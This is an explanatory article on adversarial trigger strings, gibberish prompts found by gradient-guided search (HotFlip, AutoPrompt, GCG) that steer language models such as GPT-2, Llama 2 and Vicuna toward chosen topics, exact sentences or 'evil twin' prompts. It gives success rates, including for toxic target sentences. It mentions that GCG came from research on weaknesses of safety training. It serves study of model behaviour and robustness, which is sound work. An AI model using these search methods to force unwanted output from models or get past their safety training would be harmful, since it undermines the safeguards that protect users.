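# Gibberish strings that steer language models to a chosen topic, and what they show about the models

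## What is a trigger string?

A trigger string is a short run of text that looks like nonsense to a person and yet reliably makes a language model produce a chosen kind of output. A harmless example is "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally". Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, found it with an automatic search for strings that would make a model write about whether the earth is flat. Their model was the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 117 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. (They printed the string with two equals signs at the end. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, reused it without them.)

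A language model continues whatever text it receives. GPT-2's continuations of this string were badly written and disagreed about the shape of the earth, but they kept returning to that subject. One began with stray digits, followed by an explanation that the earth's spherical shape reflects the spherical nature of space. Another described "a flat, rectangular sphere" with no rotation, then called the earth spherical a line later. A third printed a long row of zeros before mentioning the earth's "sphere of mass".

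Another string from the same search, "Earth theoristsrenheit relativitycean logic", failed. GPT-2 followed it with text about gravity, electromagnetism and Einstein. In hindsight, the readable fragments offer a clue to the different results, since the string that worked contains "spherical" and the one that failed contains "relativity". It is harder to say what the other fragments contribute, or why a model trained on ordinary prose turns such input into sentences at all.

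### How a language model processes text

According to *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Byte-pair encoding builds this vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging frequent sequences into one piece. Common words end up as single tokens and rare words as several, and the vocabulary also contains fragments that are not words. Heidenreich and Williams searched for triggers six tokens long, so their string most plausibly divides into "Historical", "theories", "earth", "spherical", "itionally" and "==". On that reading, "sphericalitionally" is two adjacent tokens, the second of which is the ending of words like "traditionally".

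Each token has an embedding, the vector the model takes as input for that token. In the smallest GPT-2, an embedding is a list of 768 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space. Rumbelow and Watkins ran a clustering algorithm over the embeddings of the GPT vocabulary and found that tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together. They also point out that most positions between these embeddings correspond to no token.

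The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for a token position after a given layer is the hidden state at that position. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, give the update rule, which in simplified notation reads:

h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + A(t, ℓ) + M(t, ℓ)

Here h(t, ℓ) is the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ. A is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. M is the contribution of the multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that works on each position separately. Some models compute A and M in parallel from the previous hidden states, while others, such as GPT-2, compute A first and feed the result into M. In both designs, a layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Only attention can carry information from "Historical" to the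 end of the string, where it can affect the continuation.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(score of i), divided by the sum of e^(score) over all tokens. The program that runs the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output. Heidenreich and Williams instead drew at random from the five most probable tokens at each step, so one string gave them several different texts.

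The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, each calculated from everything that comes before. Products of many small numbers shrink quickly and depend on length, so researchers usually report perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × the sum of ln p(token i, given all earlier tokens) ), for i from 1 to n

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, and their average is −1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A row of unrelated fragments might receive probabilities more like 1/10, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, which give a perplexity of about 464.

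Trigger strings tend to have high perplexity, meaning that the model assigns them a low probability, and to be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training text. The text that follows a trigger string can nevertheless be highly probable given the string, and so have low perplexity. This difference is almost built into the search methods, which in their basic form raise the probability of the wanted output given the string and do not penalise unreadable strings.

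### From adversarial images to adversarial text

The idea of searching for such inputs came from image recognition. Researchers had found changes to pixels, too small for a person to notice, that made a classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers later found single patterns of change that worked on almost any picture. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) adapted these universal patterns to text. Unlike a pixel, which can become slightly brighter, a token such as "earth" can only be replaced by a different token, so a reader can see the change.

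So readers can see a text attack of this kind. Wallace and colleagues found that putting the string "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of favourable film reviews cut the accuracy of a program that sorted reviews into positive and negative from 86.2% to 29.1% on those reviews. Anyone would notice the three words, but few people would read them as an opinion of the film. As with the altered picture, the change affects the model's output far more than it affects a person's judgement.

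### What each kind of string holds fixed

A film-review classifier has only two possible outputs, so it is obvious when a trigger has worked. A model that writes text has a huge number of possible outputs, so researchers have to choose which feature of them the string should hold constant. They have chosen different features, and the literature contains four kinds of string.

A topic trigger, such as the flat-earth string, steers a model to a subject without fixing the wording. Wallace and colleagues settled for this when they moved from classifiers to GPT-2. They explain that they wanted a string that worked whatever the user typed after it, but a strong language model continues the user's text grammatically, so no string could force one specific sentence in every case. They aimed instead for text of similar content. Heidenreich and Williams did the same. Their search raised the probability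 of a few target sentences, such as "the world looks flat so it is flat". They then read samples of GPT-2's output and marked whether each one discussed the issue, without checking whether any reproduced a target sentence.

A success rate here is the share of sampled outputs that a reader marks as on-topic, so it depends on the reader and on how broad the topic is. By this measure, text that says the earth is round counts as a success for the flat-earth string. Subhash and colleagues, using the same string, also got some sentences that opposed the flat-earth theory. Heidenreich and Williams scored the stance of the on-topic texts separately, since a string can reliably produce the topic without producing the intended stance.

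A fixed-text trigger steers the model to one exact sentence. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, call such strings Babel prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers started with a line of ordinary English that introduced a quotation from a named magazine critic and ended with an opening quotation mark. Pythia continued it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." A search then found ten tokens that led to the same sentence: "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat?embry" followed by an opening quotation mark. The question mark in the string stands for characters that are difficult to print.

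Rakotonirina and colleagues kept only the strings that made the model reproduce the target word for word. This test is much stricter than requiring the model to stay on a subject, and it makes sense mainly under greedy decoding. If a string gave each of twelve target tokens a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding would print the sentence every time, but random sampling from the full distribution would print it in only about 28% of attempts (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

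A twin prompt holds fixed the whole distribution of outputs that an ordinary prompt produces. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, introduced the idea and the name "evil twin". For the prompt "Describe the star formation process." they found the twin "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", using Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with about 7 billion parameters. (Rakotonirina and colleagues also call their strings evil twins, but they optimised each one for a single continuation, so in the terms used here those are fixed-text triggers.)

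There is no single right answer to check a twin against, so the measure of success is a distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p* for the original prompt, p for the twin, and P(d | p) for the probability of a text d given p. Then:

KL(p* ‖ p) = the average of ln P(d | p*) − ln P(d | p), over texts d that the model generates from p*

The divergence is zero only if both prompts give every text the same probability. Melamed and colleagues estimated it from a sample of texts the model generated from the original prompt. The star-formation twin scored 4.4. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the 100 texts used in the search and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. It proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3. If the logarithms are natural, a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the gibberish and about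 12 million times less probable after the sensible question.

The two scores show that the gibberish comes closer than the question about new stars to reproducing the particular answers that the models give to the original prompt. Rakotonirina and colleagues interpret the example more broadly, as showing that several models are more likely to give information about star formation after the gibberish than after the question. The scores do not establish this, because KL divergence compares exact wordings. The question may well lead to a good answer that opens differently or runs to a different length, and either difference raises the divergence.

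Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* defines glitch tokens as vocabulary entries that are nearly or entirely absent from a model's training. Their effect on a model's output is not fixed. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space at the front. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat this string in early 2023, it replied with "distribute". For another token, " Smartstocks", it replied with "Followers" and, a couple of weeks later, "406". An older GPT-3 model responded to such requests with evasions, insults and odd spellings. ChatGPT appeared to have been patched by 14 February 2023.

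Nobody chose "distribute" as a target. Rumbelow and Watkins recognised these tokens by the model's inability to repeat a string it had just received, and the replies could vary even at settings that should have made them identical. Strictly speaking, then, a glitch token on its own is not a trigger string. It belongs in the comparison because it is also nonsense that disturbs a model, and people easily confuse it with strings found by search.

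Success rates for different kinds of string are not comparable because the tests differ so much. If GPT-2 never printed any of the flat-earth string's target sentences, the string would score zero on exact match but still be a working topic trigger. Similarly, a twin prompt might have a low divergence even if it never produces the original prompt's most likely answer word for word.

### Two questions about the effect

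Heidenreich and Williams closed their study by asking why triggers exist and what happens inside the model when one works. In 2023, Subhash and colleagues proposed a geometric answer, that the string may act like a single vector in the same region of the model's space as the target text. But in 2025, Melamed, McCabe and Huang studied open models from several families using probes, which are simple classifiers that take hidden states as input. The probes could tell optimised strings from their ordinary counterparts with high accuracy, even though the two kinds of prompt produced similar outputs. The similar outputs therefore do not appear to come from the model turning the gibberish into the same hidden states as the ordinary prompt.

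Heidenreich and Williams also suggested that triggers perhaps echo the symbol grounding problem, the old puzzle of how symbols can mean anything to a system that only relates them to other symbols. On this view, a model that writes fluently about the earth after "sphericalitionally==" never worked with meanings at all. Rakotonirina and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They altered and deleted tokens in their nonsense strings and in ordinary sentences, and some of these changes had similar effects on both, which suggests that the strings exploit the way models process any text.

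What trigger strings show about a model's understanding therefore depends a good deal on how they work. If GPT-2 responds mainly to "earth" and "spherical", it behaves somewhat like a person who guesses the subject from a few scrambled notes. If it responds mainly to fragments with no relevant meaning, through a mechanism that ordinary sentences do not use, then its fluent output is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Much of the direct evidence comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by the standards of 2026, so findings about GPT-2 may not apply to its successors.

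## How are trigger strings found?

Researchers find trigger strings by automatic search. They choose a target text, start from a string with no relevant content, such as six copies of "a", and keep replacing its tokens with others that make the target more probable. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ strings of six tokens, so nobody can test them all. Most research on search methods has focused on how to choose which replacements to try.

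### The loss

The search reduces a number called the loss, which measures how improbable the target text is when it follows the string. For a string x and a target y of m tokens:

L(x) = −ln P(y | x) = −( the sum of ln P(token i of y, given x and the earlier tokens of y) ), for i from 1 to m

The three-token target with a perplexity of 4 from the earlier example would have a loss of 3 × ln 4, or 4.16. A string that made the target certain would have a loss of zero. Dividing the loss by the number of target tokens gives the logarithm of the target's perplexity, which *Talking Nonsense* uses to distinguish strings that nearly produce the target from those that fail completely.

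This formula suits a fixed-text trigger. To find a topic trigger, researchers average the loss over a set of sentences about the topic. Heidenreich and Williams used about ten short sentences for each side of the flat-earth question, such as "your senses are proof the world is flat". They searched for triggers separately using the supporting sentences, the opposing sentences and a mixture of both.

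Their paper, like the earlier one by Wallace and colleagues, prints a slightly different loss, which sums ln(1 − p) over the target tokens instead of −ln p. Both losses fall as p rises, but at different rates. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers −ln p by 0.69 but ln(1 − p) by only 0.01. Wallace and colleagues describe their aim as maximising the likelihood of the targets, which is what minimising −ln p does, so the difference may only be one of notation.

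### Why gradient descent fails on tokens

Gradient descent, the method used to train language models, seems like the obvious way to find trigger strings too. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss changes as each coordinate of an embedding increases. A backward pass through the model's layers computes the gradient for every token in the string at once. Gradient descent then moves each embedding a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient, and the process repeats.

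The method works if the result does not have to be text. Melamed and colleagues used it on Pythia-1.4B to turn random vectors into an imitation of an ordinary prompt. The more sample outputs they used, the closer the KL divergence came to zero. But the resulting vectors, known as a soft prompt, need not match any tokens, so nobody could type them in.

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates. The current token is at (0, 0), where the gradient is (1, −2), and the other tokens are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of size 0.1 against the gradient leads to (−0.1, 0.2). The nearest token is still (0, 0), so rounding to a real token undoes the step. A step of size 0.3 leads to (−0.3, 0.6), which rounds to the token at (0, 1). But the rounding moves the point about three-quarters as far as the step did, and the rounding doesn't use the gradient.

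Wallace and colleagues tried this combination of a gradient step and rounding, but it converged more slowly than the rule they adopted from an earlier attack on text classifiers.

### The HotFlip rule

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, considered only jumps from one real symbol to another and used the gradient to estimate the effect of each jump. The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as if it were a flat slope around the current token. Write e for the current embedding, e′ for a candidate's embedding and g for the gradient at e. Then:

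L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · g

The dot multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. L(e) is the same for every candidate, so the search can rank candidates by (e′ − e) · g alone. The candidate with the most negative score has the largest predicted fall in the loss.

In the two-dimensional example, the candidate (1, 0) scores 1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 1, so it should make the result worse. The candidate (0, 1) scores −2. The candidate (−1, 1) ranks first because it has the lowest score, −1 − 2 = −3.

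The slope is only exact at the current token, and real losses curve. Suppose that the true loss at a point (a, b) is 5 + a − 2b + 2a². Its gradient at (0, 0) is (1, −2), as before, but the last term adds a penalty that the gradient at that point does not register. Running the model on each candidate string, which takes one forward pass per candidate, would then give these values:

| Candidate | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
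|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 6 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | 2 | 4 |

(0, 1) has a lower exact loss than (−1, 1). If the search had accepted the top estimate, it would still have improved on the starting loss of 5, but it would have missed the better token. Later methods therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist and forward passes to choose from it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the rule in terms of one-hot vectors, which represent each symbol as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that symbol's place. The model multiplies this list by its table of embeddings, so by the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a symbol's entry is the dot product of that symbol's embedding and g. Subtracting the current symbol's derivative from the candidate's therefore gives (e′ − e) · g. Some later papers use one form and some the other, but both give the same ranking.

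They attacked a classifier that read news articles one character at a time and sorted them into four categories. They wanted to raise the loss of the correct category, so they looked for the change with the largest positive score. In an article about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. Estimating the best single change took one forward and one backward pass, whereas an exact comparison would have needed a forward pass for every possible character in every position.

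### From HotFlip to Greedy Coordinate Gradient

HotFlip edits a particular text. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues adapted its rule to search for a separate string that would work in front of any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, so that a replacement had to help across the batch. They also lowered the loss of a chosen output, whereas HotFlip raised the loss of the correct one. For GPT-2, they got similar results when they left the users' texts out of the search and optimised the string alone against about thirty target sentences.

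They also used forward passes to check the gradient's suggestions. Their search went through the string from left to right. At each position, it took perhaps the 20 best-scoring tokens, ran the model on each resulting string and kept the five or so strings with the lowest exact loss. Keeping several partial solutions in this way is called beam search. In tests on a film-review classifier, considering more candidates per position greatly improved the results even when the search kept only one string. For classifiers in general, keeping more strings made little or no difference, so most of the benefit there seems to have come from checking the gradient's suggestions. Heidenreich and Williams, who used the same search for their flat-earth strings, also warn that accepting the top estimate unchecked can lead to weaker triggers.

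When Wallace and colleagues restarted the search from different strings, they reached similar losses each time and concluded that many effective triggers exist. A published string such as "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally==" is therefore one of many, and the starting string partly determines which one a search finds.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) then used the method for a different purpose, to find out what models had learned in training without training them further. They studied BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (355 million), which fill in blanks in a text. For film reviews, they gave the model a review, a few trigger tokens and a blank. They searched for tokens that made the model fill the blank with one set of words after favourable reviews and another after unfavourable ones.

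At each step, AutoPrompt takes one position in the string, ranks the vocabulary by the gradient and runs the model on the top k candidates, where k was between 10 and 100. It keeps one string at a time instead of a beam. Shin and colleagues also used one batch of reviews to propose candidates and another to judge them, which makes it less likely that a token is chosen because of a quirk of one batch. The best string for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The model classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly with this string and 85.2% with "this movie was", a phrase the researchers had written by hand before running the search. Testing the model with only the handwritten phrase would therefore have underestimated its ability to classify reviews.

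Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, followed in 2023. Zou and colleagues developed it in research on the weaknesses of safety training, but the algorithm works for any target text and has become the standard way to produce the strings that this literature studies. It changes AutoPrompt in one main respect. AutoPrompt settles on a position and then compares tokens for it, while GCG lets all positions compete:

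1. Compute the gradient for every position in the string.
2. For each position, list the k tokens with the best estimated effect.
3. Make a batch of new strings, each of which changes one position to a token drawn at random from its list.
4. Run the model on every string in the batch and keep the one with the lowest exact loss.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), Cherepanova and Zou started from 20 exclamation marks and ran 1,000 rounds with 256 candidates in each. They used Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so testing every one-token change would have required about 640,000 strings per round. One target was the sentence "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the search produced a string that includes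 "wiki", "Road in" and "Minnesota edit" among pieces of German and stray brackets. The model responded with the target sentence and then described the avenue.

All these methods need gradients, which require full access to the model's parameters, and companies do not give that access for models such as GPT-4. The methods also need a lot of memory. In their 2025 study of hidden states, Melamed and colleagues ran GCG on 17 open models, but none larger than 3 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power. These limits help explain why so much of the direct evidence comes from small open models.

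### Searching for a twin prompt

For a twin prompt, a single target sentence is not enough. Melamed and colleagues began from the KL divergence between the original prompt p* and the twin p. The term ln P(d | p*) in that divergence does not depend on the twin, so no choice of p can change it, and the search can ignore it. What remains is a loss of the familiar kind, calculated over n sampled outputs d₁ to dₙ:

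L(p) = −( ln P(d₁ | p) + … + ln P(dₙ | p) )

Minimising it means finding the prompt that makes the sampled outputs most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. The search needs only the outputs, so someone who had never seen the original prompt could look for its twin.

An example shows how this differs from aiming at one sentence. Suppose a prompt leads to answer A half the time and answer B the other half. A string that gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01 is an excellent trigger for A, with a loss of 0.01. But it is a poor twin, with a KL divergence of 1.61, because B has almost disappeared. A string that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 is a perfect twin, with a divergence of zero, but its loss as a trigger for A is 0.69, and under greedy decoding it might never produce A.

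Melamed and colleagues used GCG to minimise the twin loss on Vicuna-7B for 100 ordinary prompts, with 100 outputs from each. They started GCG either from arbitrary tokens or from a prompt that GPT-4 had guessed from the same outputs. GCG beat GPT-4's guess on only 54% of the prompts when it started from arbitrary tokens. When it started from the guess, it beat the guess on 92% of the prompts and beat the string it had found from arbitrary tokens on 90%. Since GCG changes one token at a time, it apparently searches among strings similar to its starting string and often misses better ones that are less similar.

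Some searches failed from both starting points. For "I started eating healthier.", the two versions ended with divergences of 23.8 and 23.9, compared with 4.4 for the star-formation twin. Melamed and colleagues suggest that methods that can insert and delete tokens, or change several at once, might do better.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, changed both the objective and the number of models. They took an ordinary sentence and searched for a scrambled version from which a model could recover the original when asked, for example, to translate it into natural language. The objective was the log-probability of the original sentence, summed over several such requests and over two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. They used two models to find strings that depend less on the peculiarities of either. The program used each model's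 gradients to choose candidate one-token changes. Because the two models divide text into tokens differently, it converted all the candidates to plain text, pooled them and kept the one with the highest total.

Their search starts from the words of the original sentence in random order, with exclamation marks mixed in. One original read "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The final string still contains "starfish", "seastar", "collected" and all three numbers. The search may have selected these words, or it may just never have replaced them. The same doubt applies to twins that started from GPT-4's guesses, but not to the Hennepin Avenue string, where "Minnesota" can only have come from the search.

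### Why the results are gibberish

The loss contains the probability of the target given the string, P(y | x), but not the probability of the string itself, P(x). If "sphericalitionally" raises the probability of a flat-earth sentence slightly more than a readable word does, the search selects it. Readable strings make up a tiny share of all possible strings, so a search that doesn't favor them will rarely end on one.

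The search does not select for nonsense either. When Wallace and colleagues looked for triggers that would make favourable reviews seem negative, and the reverse, they banned words that express an opinion, because the search could otherwise return obvious answers such as "amazing". The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" came from a search with that ban in place.

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) makes this point using Bayes' rule. The probability that a prompt x led to an answer y, P(x | y), is proportional to P(y | x) × P(x). The usual loss includes the first factor but omits the prior, P(x), which is how likely anyone was to write that prompt. On this account, a search that ignores the prior should be expected to produce gibberish. Finding a gibberish string shows that the model can respond to it in the desired way, but gives no reason to think that the model responds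 better to gibberish in general.

### Adding a fluency term

The apparent remedy is to put the missing factor back. Melamed and colleagues added a fluency term with an adjustable weight γ:

loss = −( the average of ln P(dᵢ | p) ) − γ ln P(p)

(Their paper prints a plus sign before γ. In a loss that the search minimises, a plus sign would reward improbable strings, which contradicts both their description and their results, so it is presumably a misprint.)

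Suppose a gibberish string has a target loss of 2 and −ln P(p) of 70, while a readable one has a target loss of 3 and −ln P(p) of 30. With γ at 0.01, the totals are 2.7 and 3.3, so the gibberish has the lower total. With γ at 0.05, they are 5.5 and 4.5, so the readable string has the lower total, although it is worse at producing the target. Melamed and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 1 and chose 0.05 for their main comparison. The term made the strings more fluent and removed some of the strange tokens. It also made them worse twins, and they did better than strings found without the term on only 30% of the 100 prompts.

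The results were not very fluent either. For "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", the search with the fluency term returned "WHERE6 cantre cityzystitz divent more eco GreeZcaptx". This string matched the original prompt more closely than the one found without the term, with a divergence of 2.2 against 3.6, although the term makes the match worse on average.

Melamed and colleagues also banned tokens that did not appear in a collection of English text, about 15,000 of the 32,000. This had no statistically significant effect on how well the twins worked, so they do not depend on foreign or unusual symbols. The strings lost their special characters but remained nonsense, as in "conserplaninger eco'(friendly jak porei cities.," for the same question.

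*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a project based on the work of Wallace and colleagues, attributes the nonsense to updating the tokens of a string separately. This may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the usual loss does not reward readability even if the search changes all the tokens together. Separate updates could also explain why a fluency term helps so little. In a row of unrelated fragments, replacing one with a sensible word hardly makes the row more fluent unless its neighbours change too.

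*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a search that avoids this difficulty. The search makes small gradient-guided changes to a vector of numbers, which a network called a text generator turns into a phrase. The whole phrase can change at once, and it tends to be readable because the generator produces ordinary text. The search then ranks the phrases by a combination of their effect on the classifier and their perplexity under GPT-2.

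Nando Tezoh and colleagues replaced the gradient search with random sampling. Their program starts with a question written by a reverse model, which they trained on backward text so that it could produce a question from an answer. The program then proposes small edits, of which 60% are replacements, 20% insertions and 20% deletions. A language model supplies the new tokens, so most proposals fit the words on at least one side. After correcting for how often it proposes each kind of edit, the program always accepts an edit that makes the question and answer together more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. This lets it move on from a string that no single edit would improve.

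They tested the method on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using 371 question-answer pairs. Plain GCG found strings that made the answers much more probable than the questions people had written, but the strings had very low fluency. GCG with the full prior made the answers about as probable as the human questions did, but its strings were still noticeably less fluent. The same was true of PEZ, a variant of gradient descent that computes each gradient at the nearest real token. Sampling gave the most fluent prompts, but they made the answers slightly less probable than the human questions did.

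However, that comparison favours the sampler because it started from a readable question, while GCG and PEZ started from random tokens. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that starting from the reverse model's question also greatly improves the gradient-based methods, so some of the fluency they credit to sampling may come from the starting question.

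## How reliably do they produce the chosen topic?

On GPT-2, a typical trigger string keeps the model on a broad subject such as vaccination in more than 80% of its outputs, but on a narrow subject such as the flat earth in fewer than 20%. The best strings do much better than typical ones for both kinds of subject. Making the model take a chosen side is harder, and the chance of getting it to print a chosen sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length.

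### Four topics on GPT-2

Heidenreich and Williams ran the main experiment on topics in 2021, using the smallest GPT-2. Their four topics were the shape of the earth, the safety of vaccines, human-caused climate change and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. They turned each topic into a claim, such as "Vaccines are safe", and used three sets of target sentences (supporting, opposing and mixed), which gave 12 combinations. They collected 50 different triggers for each combination and generated 20 texts with each trigger, or 12,000 texts in all.

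They labelled the stance of each on-topic text as supporting, opposing or "other", which covers neutral, ambiguous and contradictory texts. The table shows the average share of on-topic texts across the 50 triggers, with the share for the best trigger in brackets.

| Topic | Supporting targets | Mixed targets | Opposing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety | 88% (100%) | 83% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
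| Climate change | 85% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 73% (100%) |
| PizzaGate | 17% (50%) | 50% (95%) | 39% (90%) |
| Flat earth | 17% (75%) | 19% (70%) | 6% (55%) |

Triggers for the same topic differ a lot in quality. Each score is based on only 20 texts, so if all the flat-earth triggers from supporting targets had been equally good, chance would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 16 points. Running the search many times and keeping the best trigger therefore works much better than running it once.

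The scores of the best triggers are probably somewhat too high, because the same 20 texts were used both to pick them and to score them. If all 50 vaccination triggers from supporting targets had a true rate of 88%, about four would still have scored 20 out of 20 by luck. One flat-earth trigger's score of 75% is too far above the average of 17% to be explained by luck, though a fresh sample of its texts might well give a lower figure.

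The high rates for vaccines and climate change are harder to interpret. Heidenreich and Williams withheld the triggers for the sensitive topics to prevent misuse, so readers cannot check whether those strings simply contain words like "vaccine" or "climate". They also did not measure how often an ordinary phrase about vaccines would have kept GPT-2 on the subject, or report how often two readers agreed about a text. They showed that the search easily finds strings that work for broad topics, but not that these strings work better than a readable prompt.

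The rate can depend heavily on how broadly the topic is defined. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues found a trigger that made the same GPT-2 write racist text. Heidenreich and Williams report that, of 100 outputs, 98% were judged to be about race or offensive, but only 63% were judged explicitly racist.

### Topic is easier to control than stance

The target sentences had much less influence on which side GPT-2's text took. Climate triggers tended to produce text that accepted human-caused climate change, and vaccination triggers tended to produce text against vaccines. Targets on the other side at most weakened these tendencies. The climate trigger that was best at producing supportive text even came from a search with opposing targets.

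The search method probably explains part of this. Sentences for and against vaccines share much of their vocabulary, so a string that brings up vaccines lowers the loss for both. Once GPT-2 is writing about vaccines, its training text influences what it writes about them more than the six gibberish tokens do.

For the flat earth and PizzaGate, the output's stance matched the targets' stance more closely. For example, "WTC theoriesclimate Flat Hubbard Principle" led GPT-2 to write that "the Earth is flat and the sun is not a star", which the paper uses in its title. Heidenreich and Williams speculate that believers and critics of such theories write in separate online communities, and that GPT-2 learned this separation from its training text. If the two sides use different words, a string could steer the output toward one side by favouring that side's vocabulary.

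But the evidence for control over stance on these topics is limited. For instance, the flat-earth search with opposing targets led to only about 60 on-topic texts out of 1,000, so few texts could be compared for stance. Heidenreich and Williams warn against drawing broad conclusions from such low rates. They still conclude that triggers can influence stance, though far less than they influence topic.

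### Exact sentences from Llama 2 and Vicuna

Three years later, Cherepanova and Zou set a stricter test in *Talking Nonsense*. They collected 800 target sentences, 200 of each kind: opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, opening sentences of corporate emails, and toxic sentences from a collection researchers use to test safety training. They searched for a 20-token string for each target on each of four Llama 2 and Vicuna models. A string succeeded if the model's output contained the target word for word.

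They used greedy decoding, so a given string either works every time or never works. Their success rates are therefore percentages of strings, whereas those of Heidenreich and Williams are percentages of texts. A rate of 66% on the Wikipedia sentences means the search found a working string for 132 of the 200.

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
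| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The success rates range from 13% to 81%. Vicuna was easier to steer than Llama 2 on every kind of text. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna's extensive training to be helpful may also have made it more responsive to strange input. The larger Llama 2 was harder to steer than the smaller one, but size made little difference to Vicuna, so the results from these four models do not establish a general effect of size.

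The search succeeded far less often on longer targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama 2 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% on Vicuna and below 10% on Llama 2. Some decline is unavoidable because a longer target gives the model more chances to deviate, but this decline is too steep to come from a constant risk of deviating at each token. If Vicuna's 91% reflected an equal risk at each of 10 tokens, its rate for 22 tokens would still be about 81%.

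Cherepanova and Zou propose that the string mainly influences the first few tokens of the output. After that, the model relies increasingly on the text it has already written, which may lead it away from the target. Lengthening the string from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines. Long targets may therefore be difficult partly because a short string cannot specify enough of the text.

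When the targets were random sequences of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. Cherepanova and Zou take this as support for their view that a model is easier to steer towards text to which it already assigns a high probability. Collections of text with lower average perplexity were easier targets, but there were only four collections, and there was no clear trend among individual sentences.

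There are too few strings to produce most random targets longer than the string, which is enough to explain the failures on those targets. Greedy decoding gives one output per string, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 20-token strings can lead to at most 32,000²⁰ different outputs, while there are 32,000²¹ possible sequences of 21 tokens. Even a perfect search could make the model begin its output with at most one in 32,000 of those sequences. Sensible sentences make up a tiny share of all sequences, so this limit doesn't necessarily affect them.

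All these rates depend on the search method as well as the model. On the Wikipedia sentences and the smaller Llama 2, AutoPrompt succeeded 15% of the time and GCG 40%, so a working string may still exist when a search fails. The rates also apply only to the exact strings the search found, since changing a single token usually makes a string fail.

### Strings that miss the sentence but hit the subject

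One failed search looked for a string that would make Vicuna-7B write "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza." Vicuna's answer began with the same ten words but credited the album to Glintshake, which it described as a post-hardcore band, and then gave a release date and two singles. The string scores zero on the exact-match test, but it clearly works as a topic trigger because the model wrote about a Russian album called *Moskva*.

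Other strings failed completely. A string meant to produce a sentence about someone named Eric and his oppressive mortgage led Vicuna to write about cleaning services. One meant to produce an email about the abstract of a presentation led Llama 2 to reply that the message was cryptic and offer an interpretation.

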